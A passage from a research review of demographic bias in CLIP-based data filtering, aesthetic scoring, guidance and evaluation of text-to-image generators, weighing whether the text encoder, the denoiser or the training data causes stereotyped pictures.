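A threshold can turn a slight difference in similarity into a large difference in how many pictures are kept. Suppose a dataset contains equally many pictures of female and male nurses, and the men's pictures score 0.01 lower on average. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 (the numbers in this example are invented). If 30% of the women's pictures pass, only 23% of the men's do, so 56% of the pictures kept show women. A stricter threshold that passes 10% of the women's pictures raises that share to 59%.

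### Who passed the DataComp filter

Hong and colleagues applied the DataComp filter to 12.8 million pairs, of which 3.84 million passed. The data did not include the gender, age or race of the people shown, so the researchers searched the captions for identity words and labelled faces with Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service.

Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. Captions that mentioned women passed 61% of the time, about twice the overall rate of 30%. Part of that difference comes from language, since 48% of all English captions passed. At these rates, English rose from 35.5% of the captions before filtering to about 57% afterwards.

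In a sample of 100,000 images, Rekognition found about 11,000 with exactly one face. Among these, male faces outnumbered female ones by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. Among the youngest people, however, girls were more common than boys and passed the filter more often. The filter therefore tended to favour whichever gender was already more common at a given age. The researchers call this exclusion amplification.

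Race did not follow this pattern. Black and Latino faces passed more often than White faces, although two thirds of the faces were White, and Asian faces passed least often. These figures are less reliable because the researchers assigned race using CLIP, which was also the filter, by comparing the faces' embeddings with those of portraits in a face database.

Captions with words such as "queen" and "girl" passed more often if they also mentioned a woman, and those with words such as "technology" and "career" passed more often if they mentioned a man. This is consistent with CLIP giving stereotyped combinations a higher score. But the researchers show only the words with the widest gaps, and some of those gaps could be due to chance.

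Pass rates also varied by type of website and were highest for pairs from stock photo sites, 20 percentage points above the next category. The filter may be working as intended here, since agencies need accurate captions to sell their pictures. Favoring stock photos could still strengthen stereotypes. If most nurses in stock photos are women, keeping more stock photos means keeping more pictures of female nurses, even if CLIP scores both sexes equally.

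Hong and colleagues similarly note that, in all their results, a group may pass more often because its pictures come from websites with better alt text, so the pass rates don't prove that CLIP responds to the group itself. A better test would keep the caption the same and change only the person in the picture.

Research on LAION has the same problem. Girrbach and colleagues found that crime-related content in LAION-400M was linked more strongly than expected with men and with people who looked Black or Middle Eastern. Every pair in that dataset had passed the CLIP filter. Without the discarded pairs, nobody can tell whether the filter strengthened or weakened those links.

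### The aesthetic predictor

LAION also used CLIP to pick attractive images. It collected ratings from people who had been asked how much they liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10, and trained a model to predict them. The first version, which LAION trained on only 5,000 ratings, was linear:

$$\text{score}(x) = w\cdot z(x) + b$$

Here z(x) is the image's CLIP ViT-L/14 embedding, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The embedding is the predictor's only input, so the score can depend on anything CLIP encodes, including gender and race, but not on qualities CLIP leaves out. If w points partly in the direction that separates pictures of women from pictures of men, one group gets higher scores.

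A second version used a small neural network and three larger sets of ratings. LAION applied it to the English part of LAION-5B. About 1.2 billion images scored at least 4.5, but only about 625,000 of them scored at least 6.5. CompVis used images that scored above 5 in the later stages of training Stable Diffusion 1. Willison (2022) and Andy Baio built a search tool for 12 million records from the images that scored 6 or higher, so that people could look through part of the training data.

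*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced where the ratings came from. About 60% of the 428,632 training images came from an English-language photography contest site. Most of the rest were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, 50 of whom supplied 87.4% of the ratings, and the remainder were logos rated by 18 volunteers. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and said he weighted the three sets equally because of his "subjective taste". LAION later described the datasets as limited.

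Taylor and colleagues then compared captions above and below a score of 6.5. Captions that mentioned women were more common above the threshold than expected by chance, while those that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 of the high-scoring captions, "gay" in 102 and "non-binary" in none. For women, the aesthetic predictor seems to have the opposite effect to the DataComp filter, which lowered their share of faces. But this audit measured mentions in captions while the DataComp audit measured faces, and a picture of a woman often has a caption without the word "woman".

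The predictor also scored 249,351 images of objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 of them reached 6.5, nearly all of them paintings, prints and photographs by Western or Japanese artists. None of the 6,191 images from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards Western art. However, the department with the lowest median score was Greek and Roman art, which is part of the Western tradition. Both results would make sense if the predictor gives lower scores to sculptures and other objects photographed on their own, and the researchers acknowledge that it favours flat, figurative art.

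Among paintings from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, realistic pictures scored highest. The predictor gave a score of at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. Only three of 1,923 nudes scored that high, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits. This counts against the idea that the predictor simply scores pictures higher for nudity, although the result might be different for photographs.

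Skin colour is harder to test, as *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) shows. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in a picture step by step and left the rest unchanged. On 54 faces generated by SDXL, the predictor gave darker skin higher scores. Picking the highest-scoring of four versions shifted the skin tone by 26.1 degrees on a standard scale of lightness, roughly one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use. On 210 real photos, the shift was 0.2 degrees, which was not statistically significant. The original photo mostly scored higher than any altered version, and changing the lightness of the background lowered the score about as much as changing the skin.

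Xu concludes that tests on generated faces are misleading. Real faces are the better guide for a filter that selects web photos, but the result on generated faces may be more relevant to a program that ranks generated pictures.

How much of this comes from CLIP is unclear, because the raters' taste and CLIP's embeddings both affect the score. LAION wanted attractive pictures and chose raters to define them, so the preference for realism is at least partly LAION's choice. According to LAION, a volunteer has since retrained the predictor on the same three sets of ratings with embeddings from another CLIP model, ViT-H/14. If both predictors gave higher scores to the same groups, the ratings would be the more likely cause, although the two CLIP models may share some associations.

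### The guidance scale

To choose the scale s for classifier-free guidance, developers generate pictures for thousands of captions at each candidate scale and plot the average CLIP score against the FID. Nichol and colleagues published such a curve for GLIDE, Google for Imagen, and CompVis for Stable Diffusion. As the scale rises from 1, the CLIP score rises quickly at first and then more slowly. FID typically improves for a while and then gets worse, because strong guidance makes the pictures less varied.

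Developers can use the curve to rule out settings that are worse on both measures, but not to choose among the rest. FID is best at a fairly low scale, and the CLIP score is best at a high one. The standard program for Stable Diffusion uses 7.5, near the top of the range from 1.5 to 8 that CompVis plotted. CompVis' model card doesn't explain that choice, and the developers may simply have liked the pictures. But of the two measures on the curve, only the CLIP score supports such a high scale.

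The earlier example of the nurses assumed that half the people in the training images were women, and a guidance scale of 3 raised the share of women among nurses from 70% to 93%. The same calculation gives results for other scales and for a much milder imbalance:

| Guidance scale | Women, starting from 70% | Women, starting from 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 3 | 93% | 65% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |
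| 7.5 | 99.8% | 82% |

If the training images as a whole are not balanced, the overall share matters too. For a group g and a prompt c, the generated share is proportional to

$$p(g)\left[\frac{p(g|c)}{p(g)}\right]^{s}$$

Guidance exaggerates the difference between images that match the prompt and images in general. Suppose women make up 40% of the people in the training images and half of those captioned "teacher". At a guidance scale of 3, 69% of the generated teachers would be women.

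Real samplers don't follow this calculation exactly, even with perfect networks, because they combine two predictions at every noise level instead of sharpening the distribution of finished images. The calculation gives the likely direction of the effect but not its size.

The published curves can't fill that gap, because neither CLIP score nor FID measures who is in the pictures. OpenAI's GLIDE results on churches and vases of roses fit the calculation, but they don't measure demographic skew. A simple test would be to generate 1,000 images of nurses at guidance scales of 1, 3 and 7.5 from the same starting noise and count the women. If the generator used another text encoder, CLIP wouldn't cause any difference in the counts, but it could still have influenced the developer's choice of 7.5.

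### Ranking and improving pictures

OpenAI announced the first DALL-E together with CLIP in January 2021. To get better results, OpenAI generated 512 pictures for each prompt and used CLIP to rank them by similarity to the prompt. The published examples were the top-ranked pictures. Because ranking only chooses among pictures the generator has already made, it can't create strange textures or add a person the generator would never draw, unlike programs that maximise CLIP similarity.

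The more pictures a developer generates to choose from, the more a difference in CLIP scores between groups affects who gets chosen. Suppose half the generated nurses are women and the women score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average, which is a small difference. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring of four pictures, about 58% of the chosen nurses are women. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 512, just over 70% are.

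A program can also use the score to improve a picture. In one method, ReNO, it repeatedly adjusts the random noise ε from which a generator G starts, so that the picture for prompt p gets a higher score R:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} R\bigl(G(\varepsilon,p),\,p\bigr)$$

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used this method to test whether scorers change the people in a picture. They first searched for noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender from a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor". They then ran ReNO with different scorers, including HPS and ImageReward, which are both trained on human choices between generated pictures. HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP, and ImageReward is built on a different model, BLIP.

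| Scorer | Non-White people classified as White afterwards |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 36.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| HPS | 89.2% |

With CLIP as the scorer, more than 26% of the women were also classified as men afterwards. With ImageReward, more than 39% were.

When the researchers ran the method in reverse, to lower the score, the people mostly kept their original race. The direction of the score therefore matters, which counts against the explanation that the starting noise was unusual and any change would have led back to the generator's own default. A more serious weakness is the classifier, which compares each picture's CLIP embedding with those of real portraits. Raising a CLIP score could shift that embedding without making the person look different to a human viewer.

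Even if the table is accurate, it doesn't show that CLIP caused most of the effect. ImageReward doesn't contain CLIP, yet it changed race about twice as often as plain CLIP did. The human choices used to train ImageReward and HPS, or the pictures people had to choose from, may have caused most of the effect.

PickScore, another CLIP model fine-tuned on people's choices, made pictures more sexual. The share of pictures a detector flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. As with the aesthetic predictor, the preference may come as much from the raters as from CLIP.

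### Comparing models

When developers compare generators by average CLIP score, a model can gain points by drawing the people CLIP expects. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, measured this with photos of doctors and nurses from Google Images. They compared all the men and all the women with both words:

| Prompt | Photos of men | Photos of women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.020 |
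| "nurse" | 0.772 | 0.833 | −0.061 |

Both rows use the same photos, so better pictures of one sex can't explain why men score higher in one row and women in the other. Differences in clothing might explain it, if the male doctors looked more like typical doctors than the female doctors did, and the female nurses looked more like typical nurses than the male nurses did.

Kuchlous and colleagues' figures imply that a model that draws only male doctors and only female nurses would score an average of 0.8165 over the doctor and nurse prompts, 2.5% higher than a balanced model's 0.7963. They write that its advantage over a balanced model is more than 5%, but their figures give a 5.2% advantage only over a model that draws only female doctors and only male nurses.

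The percentages also depend on the scale, and the scores in the table are strangely high. In DataComp, 70% of image-text pairs scored below 0.281 with one CLIP model and below 0.243 with another. Perhaps the researchers rescaled the values in the table, so the absolute gain of 0.02 is hard to compare with the differences between real generators. The gain would also be smaller in a typical evaluation, where most captions don't mention a job. If one prompt in twenty had a gap like this, the average score would rise by 0.001.

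The bias could matter more when a developer tunes the guidance scale for pictures of people. With a gap of 0.061, the extra women produced at a scale of 3 in the idealised example would by themselves add 0.014 to the average score for "nurse". The CLIP score would then rise partly because the pictures had become more stereotyped, but the developer would take the rise as a sign that they matched the prompt better.

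Kuchlous and colleagues also propose a standard for a fair metric. Let s be the metric's score for image i and prompt b, and s* the score the image deserves. For every group of images I, the average error must stay below some limit α:

$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{i\in I}\bigl[s^*(b,i)-s(b,i)\bigr]\Bigr| \le \alpha$$

If pictures of men and women should get the same average score, a model can raise its average score by at most 2α by changing the proportion of men to women. The gap between the scores for men and women for "nurse" means α is at least 0.03 for CLIP on this test, which is more than the whole gap for "doctor".

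Testers can look for gender bias in CLIP using text alone. The researchers compared CLIP's text embedding of each of 12 occupations with the embeddings of its male and female versions. "Firefighter" had a similarity of 0.971 with "male firefighter" and 0.919 with "female firefighter". Nine of the occupations, including "teacher" and "librarian", were closer to the male version, while "nurse", "receptionist" and "hairdresser" were closer to the female one.

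Their proposed correction, called subclass-score, compares each picture with several versions of the prompt and keeps the best result:

$$s(b,i)=\max_{\ell}\ s(a_\ell+b,\,i)$$

Here a<sub>ℓ</sub> is an added word such as "male" or "female". A picture of a female doctor is then scored against "female doctor", so it no longer loses points because CLIP associates doctors with men. In the test, the score stayed roughly the same whatever the share of men in the images. Averaging the image embeddings before comparing them with the prompt did not remove the bias.

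Subclass-score requires someone to decide which words to add, and it can be skewed if CLIP matches "male doctor" with men more closely than it matches "female doctor" with women. Because the correction removes the reward for stereotypes but adds none for balance, a model that draws only male doctors scores as well as a balanced one. Developers who want balance have to measure it separately.

Later tests suggest that the bias extends well beyond two occupations. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, a comparison that the DataComp audit lacked. Across the scorers they tested, including CLIP, men's faces tended to score higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and women's faces for jobs that mostly women do. The effect was weaker in pictures that also showed uniforms and workplaces. Generators usually draw these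 too, so tests on faces alone probably overstate the problem.

By 2026, researchers had several alternatives to the plain CLIP score, such as VQAScore, which has a model answer whether the picture shows what the text describes. But CLIP remained in use, often inside other scorers. Of the six scorers that Abdel Magid and colleagues say they tested, one is CLIP itself and three are built on it: PickScore, HPS and LAION's aesthetic predictor. Taylor and colleagues report that LAION had not released a newer aesthetic model by January 2026.

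It is harder to tell how much CLIP scores still influence commercial generators. Stability AI named the LAION datasets behind its early models, but its model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data", without naming the filter.

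## Does the bias come from the text encoder, the denoiser or the data?

Stable Diffusion draws mostly men for some occupations and mostly women for others. Researchers have blamed CLIP's text encoder, the denoiser and the training images. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) describes the field as still divided over whether the encoder or the denoiser is responsible. The training images account for much of the pattern, and adjusting the encoder can weaken it, but how much each of the three contributes is still unknown.

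### What each explanation predicts

If the encoder causes the bias, replacing only the encoder should change the share of women in the generated pictures. If the training images cause it, balancing them should remove the skew with any encoder. If the denoiser causes it, the generated pictures should be more skewed than the training images with the same captions, and a different denoiser design should change the skew.

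The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) calls the text encoder the first entry point for bias. It argues that an encoder that associates "doctor" mainly with men restricts the picture before drawing even begins. In theory, this doesn't follow. The denoiser's training loss is lowest when it predicts the average noise for a given noisy image z and prompt vectors c:

$$\epsilon^*(z,c) = \mathbb{E}[\epsilon\mid z,c]$$

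If the encoder never gives two captions the same vectors, c identifies the caption. An ideal denoiser would then draw women for a caption exactly as often as they appear in the training images with that caption, no matter how close CLIP places "doctor" to "man".

Real denoisers fall short of this, especially with prompts that match no training caption. They probably treat such a prompt much like the captions with the most similar vectors, so the encoder's associations should matter most for unfamiliar prompts. Many bias tests use short prompts such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", which differ a lot from typical web captions.

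### How closely the pictures follow the training images

The linear fit by Girrbach and colleagues, described earlier, links Stable Diffusion's gender bias to the images in LAION-400M. But the study didn't measure the bias of the text encoder inside Stable Diffusion. It used OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M, while Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 use a text encoder that OpenAI trained on private data. Their denoisers were trained on parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to resemble LAION-400M.

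Girrbach and colleagues report that the data predict 60% to 70% of gender bias. This figure measures how well the data predict differences between words, not how much of the bias the data caused. Suppose women make up 40%, 50% and 60% of the training images for three occupations, and 30%, 50% and 70% of the generated ones. The fit is perfect, although the generator has doubled every imbalance. The fit would also be perfect if the generated shares were 20%, 30% and 40%, with every occupation shifted towards men by 20 percentage points. The unexplained 30% to 40% does not measure the encoder's contribution, since it includes labelling errors and any differences between LAION-400M and the images Stable Diffusion learned from.

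To detect amplification, researchers have to compare the shares themselves in the training and generated images. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1.8 million LAION images and about 150 occupations. The generated images were more skewed than the training images for 56% of the occupations, about equally skewed for 22% and less skewed for 22%. Teachers were almost balanced in the training images but not in the generated ones, while the skew for aides changed direction. A denoiser that exaggerated every imbalance would not produce this mixture.

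Friedrich and colleagues also ran an association test on CLIP ViT-L/14. The association with science over the arts was stronger for pictures of men than for pictures of women (d = 0.63), as was the association with engineering over caregiving (d = 0.57). The test compared only images, so it concerns CLIP's image encoder. The audit found bias in the data, in CLIP and in the output, but it did not measure the text encoder that connects them. The researchers write that it is difficult to attribute the differences to one component.

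Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, show that the choice of captions for the comparison strongly affects the result. For 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures with each of four short prompts and measured amplification as

$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|$$

Here G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training images. For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, an amplification of 15 percentage points. But more than half of the training captions state the person's gender, often because it is unusual for the job. For mechanics, 68% of the images of women had a caption that stated gender, compared with 30% of the images of men. The test prompts don't mention gender, so training images whose captions don't mention it either are a fairer comparison. Only 10% of the engineers in those images were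 women, the same as in the generated pictures.

The table shows the average amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each comparison.

| Training captions and prompts compared | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Short prompts, all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Short prompts, captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Short prompts, captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Short prompts, similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
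| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions without gender words used as prompts | 2.05 |

About two thirds of the apparent bias amplification disappeared once the training captions resembled the prompts. When the training captions were used as prompts, the encoder and denoiser together added very little bias, much as theory predicts for an ideal denoiser. Seshadri and colleagues call this small increase a lower bound, because users rarely type training captions.

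The encoder can have more influence with ordinary prompts, where wording has a large effect. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) reports that adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. The training images may contain these patterns, but the encoder helps determine which training captions a new prompt resembles.

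Seshadri and colleagues' low averages also exclude any occupation whose skew changed direction between the training images and the generated ones. An occupation with 55% women in the training images and 20% in the generated ones would have counted as 25 points of amplification if it had been included. They also acknowledge that their method can't separate CLIP's contribution from the denoiser's.

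### Following gender through the model

Another approach is to look for bias at each stage of generation. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, wrote prompts in groups of three that differed only in the word for the person, such as "person", "woman" and "man". They generated each group from the same starting noise and measured how similar the neutral version was to the other two, first in the text encoder's output and then in the finished compressed picture. These are the average cosine similarities for prompts based on 418 web captions:

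| | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: neutral and feminine | 0.909 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Text: neutral and masculine | 0.931 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Picture: neutral and feminine | 0.770 | 0.767 | 0.755 |
| Picture: neutral and masculine | 0.798 | 0.790 | 0.782 |

The neutral version was closer to the masculine one at both stages in all three models. Wu and colleagues conclude that gender bias originates in the text embedding and persists through generation. However, the text embedding comes first, so a bias that the encoder and the denoiser had learned separately would also seem to start there.

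Their own figures are evidence against a simple transfer of bias from text to picture. The gap in the text similarities fell from 0.022 in version 1.4 to 0.002 in version 2.0, which has a different encoder, while the gap for the pictures only fell from 0.028 to 0.023. Part of the drop for text is due to scale, because the newer encoder places all three prompts closer together. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives a distance, and the ratio of two distances is less sensitive to scale. By this measure, the feminine text was 32% further from the neutral text than the masculine text was in version 1.4, but only about 11% in version 2.0. For the pictures, the figures were 14% and 11%.

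The pictures changed less between the two versions than one would expect if the text encoder were the main cause. The training images are a plausible alternative, since 42% of the people Girrbach and colleagues detected in LAION-400M were men and 35% were women. But Stability AI changed the training images as well as the text encoder, so the comparison doesn't show where the bias comes from.

Wu and colleagues found gender differences in the rest of the picture too. Objects named in the prompt mostly appeared equally often for women and men, but unnamed ones did not. Children and food appeared more often with feminine prompts, and sports-related content with masculine ones. Some of these unnamed objects were in areas where no word of the prompt had strong cross-attention, which suggests the denoiser added them from what it had learned about whole scenes. The prompt could still have affected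 them indirectly, through other parts of the picture.

Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, give CLIP a much larger role. They used 1,000 nouns as prompts and recorded the numbers inside the text encoder and the denoiser. They then used simple linear models to predict from these numbers how people had rated the same nouns on 229 attributes, such as whether a bear is dangerous. The predictions were most accurate at the text encoder's final layer and less accurate in the denoiser. They conclude that CLIP supplies the meaning and the denoiser acts as a "visual decoder".

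This is reasonable evidence that CLIP's output contains a lot of general knowledge about objects. But a linear model tests how easily it can read off an attribute, and that may be harder from a noisy picture even if the denoiser has learned just as much about the attribute. The study also provides little evidence about stereotypes, because almost all the nouns were objects or animals, and the predictions for "Is it a person?" and "Is it a specific gender?" were not reliably better than chance.

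Other researchers have looked for gender inside the denoiser. *FairFlow* (2026) generates a picture from one prompt while copying a single layer's values from the generation for another prompt, which names the same occupation but a different gender or race. It then measures how close the result comes to the second picture:

$$C(l) = 1-\text{LPIPS}\bigl(x_l^{(s\leftarrow t)},\,x^{(t)}\bigr)$$

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, so a high C means that copying layer l carried over much of the change. In FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, a few layers had most of the influence. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* cites work that found individual features in the denoiser that control gender. But any network that draws people needs such features, and changing them will change who appears. Finding them doesn't explain why a prompt that leaves gender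 open produces mostly men or mostly women.

### LightFair: measuring and adjusting the encoder

*LightFair* (2025) presents the text encoder as a key and overlooked cause of bias in Stable Diffusion. It measures bias by how much closer a neutral prompt such as "photo portrait of a doctor" lies to one gender than to the other, once for text and once for pictures:

$$D_{\text{Text}} = \bigl|s(t,t_m)-s(t,t_f)\bigr|,\qquad D_{\text{Image}} = \bigl|s(\bar v,\bar v_m)-s(\bar v,\bar v_f)\bigr|$$

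Here s is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). The text embeddings t, t<sub>m</sub> and t<sub>f</sub> are for the neutral prompt, the same prompt with "male" added, and the same prompt with "female" added. The vectors v̄, v̄<sub>m</sub> and v̄<sub>f</sub> are the average CLIP image embeddings of the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from each of those prompts.

The researchers first used a mixed version that compares the neutral text with the average pictures of men and women. They computed it for 80 occupations and generated 500 pictures for each. Occupations with a larger difference in distance generally had more skewed pictures. The encoder could have caused the skew, but CLIP and the denoiser could also have learned the same stereotypes from similar data. *FAIRT2V* (2026) has the same problem, since it names text conditioning as the primary source of bias in video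 generators partly because CLIP's gender associations for 16 occupations correlated with who appeared in the videos.

*LightFair* then compared D<sub>Text</sub> with D<sub>Image</sub> for six occupations. The distances were larger for pictures, and the researchers conclude that the denoiser amplifies the encoder's bias. This conclusion assumes that a given distance represents the same amount of bias in texts as in pictures.

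Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of the pictures for "doctor" show men. If the average pictures of male and female doctors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, D<sub>Image</sub> is 0.061. If their similarity is 0.8, D<sub>Image</sub> is 0.124, although the share of men is the same. D<sub>Image</sub> could therefore exceed D<sub>Text</sub> simply because CLIP separates pictures of men and women more than it separates the phrases "male doctor" and "female doctor". Dividing each difference by the distance between the male and female pictures or phrases (1 minus their cosine similarity) would largely correct for this, giving 0.61 and 0.62 in the example.

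The measurements also depend on CLIP. If CLIP places a picture of a female chief executive near pictures of men because of her suit and office, D<sub>Image</sub> reflects CLIP's bias as well as the generator's. Counting the women and men in the pictures would measure the output better.

*LightFair* also includes an intervention, which is more informative than the distances. The researchers left the denoiser unchanged and fine-tuned the text encoder with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The main loss was the standard deviation of the distances between the neutral text and the average picture for each group:

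$$\ell_o = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}(s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

A is the set of groups, s<sub>i</sub> is the distance for group i and s̄ is the average distance. If "doctor" had a distance of 0.70 from pictures of men and 0.76 from pictures of women, the loss would be 0.03. The loss is zero when the distances are equal. Two more terms keep the picture quality similar across groups and stop the text embedding from moving too far from pictures of the occupation.

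During generation, the original encoder guides the first quarter of the denoising steps and the adjusted one guides the rest. Gender was hardly visible in the early steps, so the researchers could keep the image layout set by the original encoder without determining the person's gender. Switching much later had little effect because the face had already taken shape.

The next table shows the bias scores before and after the change. A score of 0 means that all groups appear equally often.

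| | Gender, before | Gender, after | Race, before | Race, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

If the gender score is the difference between the two shares, 0.73 corresponds to an average split of 86.5% to 13.5%, and 0.30 to a split of 65% to 35%. The improvement was much smaller for 30 prompts taken from real captions, where the score in version 1.5 fell from 0.61 to 0.48.

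Adjusting the encoder alone can therefore remove much of the skew in simple prompts, so whether the denoiser draws stereotypes depends at least partly on the vectors it receives. But the experiment doesn't show that the skew came from the encoder. Adding "female" to half of the prompts for "CEO" would also balance the pictures, but that wouldn't show that the original prompt had caused the imbalance. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew the right gender 98.41% of the time when a caption stated it, so the denoiser can follow such a signal.

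A better test of the cause would be to train a new denoiser on the original images with the adjusted encoder. An ideal denoiser would relearn the skew from the images. Something similar may happen in language models. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning did little to prevent discriminatory results afterwards.

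### Why the contributions may not add up

CLIP and Stable Diffusion's denoiser both learned from web images and captions, so their biases are correlated. Girrbach and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 across occupations between bias in the training images and bias in the generated pictures. Suppose the encoder's bias also has a correlation of 0.80 with each of them. The training images alone would explain 64% of the variation in the output, as would the encoder alone, but together they would explain only 71%. Each would uniquely explain 7 percentage points, and the other 57 could come from either.

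The encoder's bias also has a source in its training data. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) tested 43 CLIP models for the snap judgements that people make from faces. The more widely people share such a judgement, the more strongly it appeared in CLIP. Judgements about qualities that nobody can see in a face, such as trustworthiness, appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset. Ghate and colleagues cite a comparison of 131 CLIP models in which the choice and filtering of training data predicted bias better than model design or size.

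Wolfe and colleagues also found biased impressions of faces in Stable Diffusion models that use CLIP as the text encoder. This is consistent with the bias coming from the encoder, but the denoisers were also trained on many captioned faces. Where CLIP filtered those images, its associations could have reached the denoiser through the training data as well as through the prompt.

Finally, the effect of one component can depend on another, because the denoiser learns from the encoder's output. Suppose researchers trained four generators and got these shares of women for "nurse":

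| | Skewed images | Balanced images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder | 90% | 60% |
| Encoder without the stereotype | 75% | 50% |

Going from the fully balanced system to the usual one adds 40 points. Changing the images first attributes 25 points to the images and 15 to the encoder, while changing the encoder first attributes 10 points to the encoder and 30 to the images. Both calculations are valid, so a statement such as "the encoder causes a quarter of the bias" is unclear without the whole table.

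### An experiment that could separate them

A factorial experiment trains a generator for every combination of the components. With two encoders, two sets of images and two denoiser designs, that makes eight generators. The average effect of the encoder on the share of women, p, would be

$$\text{Encoder effect} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{d,n}\bigl(p_{\text{CLIP},d,n}-p_{\text{other},d,n}\bigr)$$

where d stands for the set of images and n for the denoiser design. The four differences in the sum would also show whether the encoder matters more with skewed images or with a particular denoiser. Researchers would have to train each combination more than once, because two training runs can differ by chance.

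The two encoders should differ only in their training data. For example, one CLIP model could be trained on ordinary web images and the other on images with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. To balance the generator's training images, the researchers should replace some pictures but keep the captions, since removing captions would change which prompts resemble the training captions. Neither set of images should have been filtered with CLIP.

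The test prompts should include training captions and short prompts. If the theory of an ideal denoiser is roughly right, the encoder should make little difference for the captions and more for the short prompts. Running each test with and without strong classifier-free guidance would separate what the denoiser learned from what guidance exaggerates. People should count the women and men in the images, or at least check the results of a classifier that isn't based on CLIP.

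Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Stable Diffusion 2.0 changed the encoder and the training images at the same time. OpenAI's two GLIDE models differed only in their training images, but GLIDE has its own text encoder, so comparing them provides no information about CLIP's. An outside team couldn't train a balanced version of OpenAI's CLIP, since its training data remain private. The team would have to use encoders trained on public data, and the results might not hold for the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.

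## Replacing CLIP with T5 and large language models

If CLIP's text encoder were the main source of stereotyped pictures, generators without it should produce fewer of them. Developers have built many such generators since 2022 because they wanted pictures that follow long and precise prompts. They first used T5, alone or alongside CLIP, and by 2025 several leading open systems used a large language model as their text encoder. The limited evidence on who appears in the pictures shows no improvement.

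### Where CLIP's text encoder falls short

The simplest problem is CLIP's limit of 75 prompt tokens, which fits only about three sentences. Word order is harder to fix, and CLIP probably struggles with it for the same reason that DALL-E 2 swapped the colours of the cubes in its images.

In *oboro*, a technical report on a Japanese generator for anime production, Mizutani, Matano and colleagues (2025) say T5 handles spatial relations and requests for specific lettering more accurately than CLIP. In their view, the second CLIP encoder in SDXL improved the handling of nuance but not of sentence structure. *Generative Models* similarly describes CLIP's vectors as good for overall concepts and style but weak for complex layouts and written text.

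CLIP was not the only reason image generators put objects in the wrong place. Web captions, which generators train on, usually name the main subject and leave out the layout. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of more detailed captions in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper on Stable Diffusion 3. They trained two small generators of the same design, one on the original captions and one on an even mix of original captions and detailed ones written by CogVLM, a model that describes images. On GenEval, a benchmark of simple scenes, the mixed captions raised the share of pictures with objects in the right position from 6.5% to 18.0%, and the share with the right colour on each object from 11.8% to 24.8%.

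Stable Diffusion 3 includes T5, so T5 had presumably not solved these problems for the generator trained on web captions. A denoiser can't learn what "to the left of" looks like from captions that never mention it, however well the encoder distinguishes left from right. Captions written by a model also bring a new risk, because they may include the model's assumptions about the people in a picture.

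### Imagen's comparison of T5 with CLIP

Google's Imagen has no CLIP text encoder. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained versions of Imagen with different frozen text encoders, including CLIP's and the largest T5, the 4.6-billion-parameter T5-XXL. On MS-COCO captions, the CLIP and T5-XXL versions performed about equally on both CLIP score and FID.

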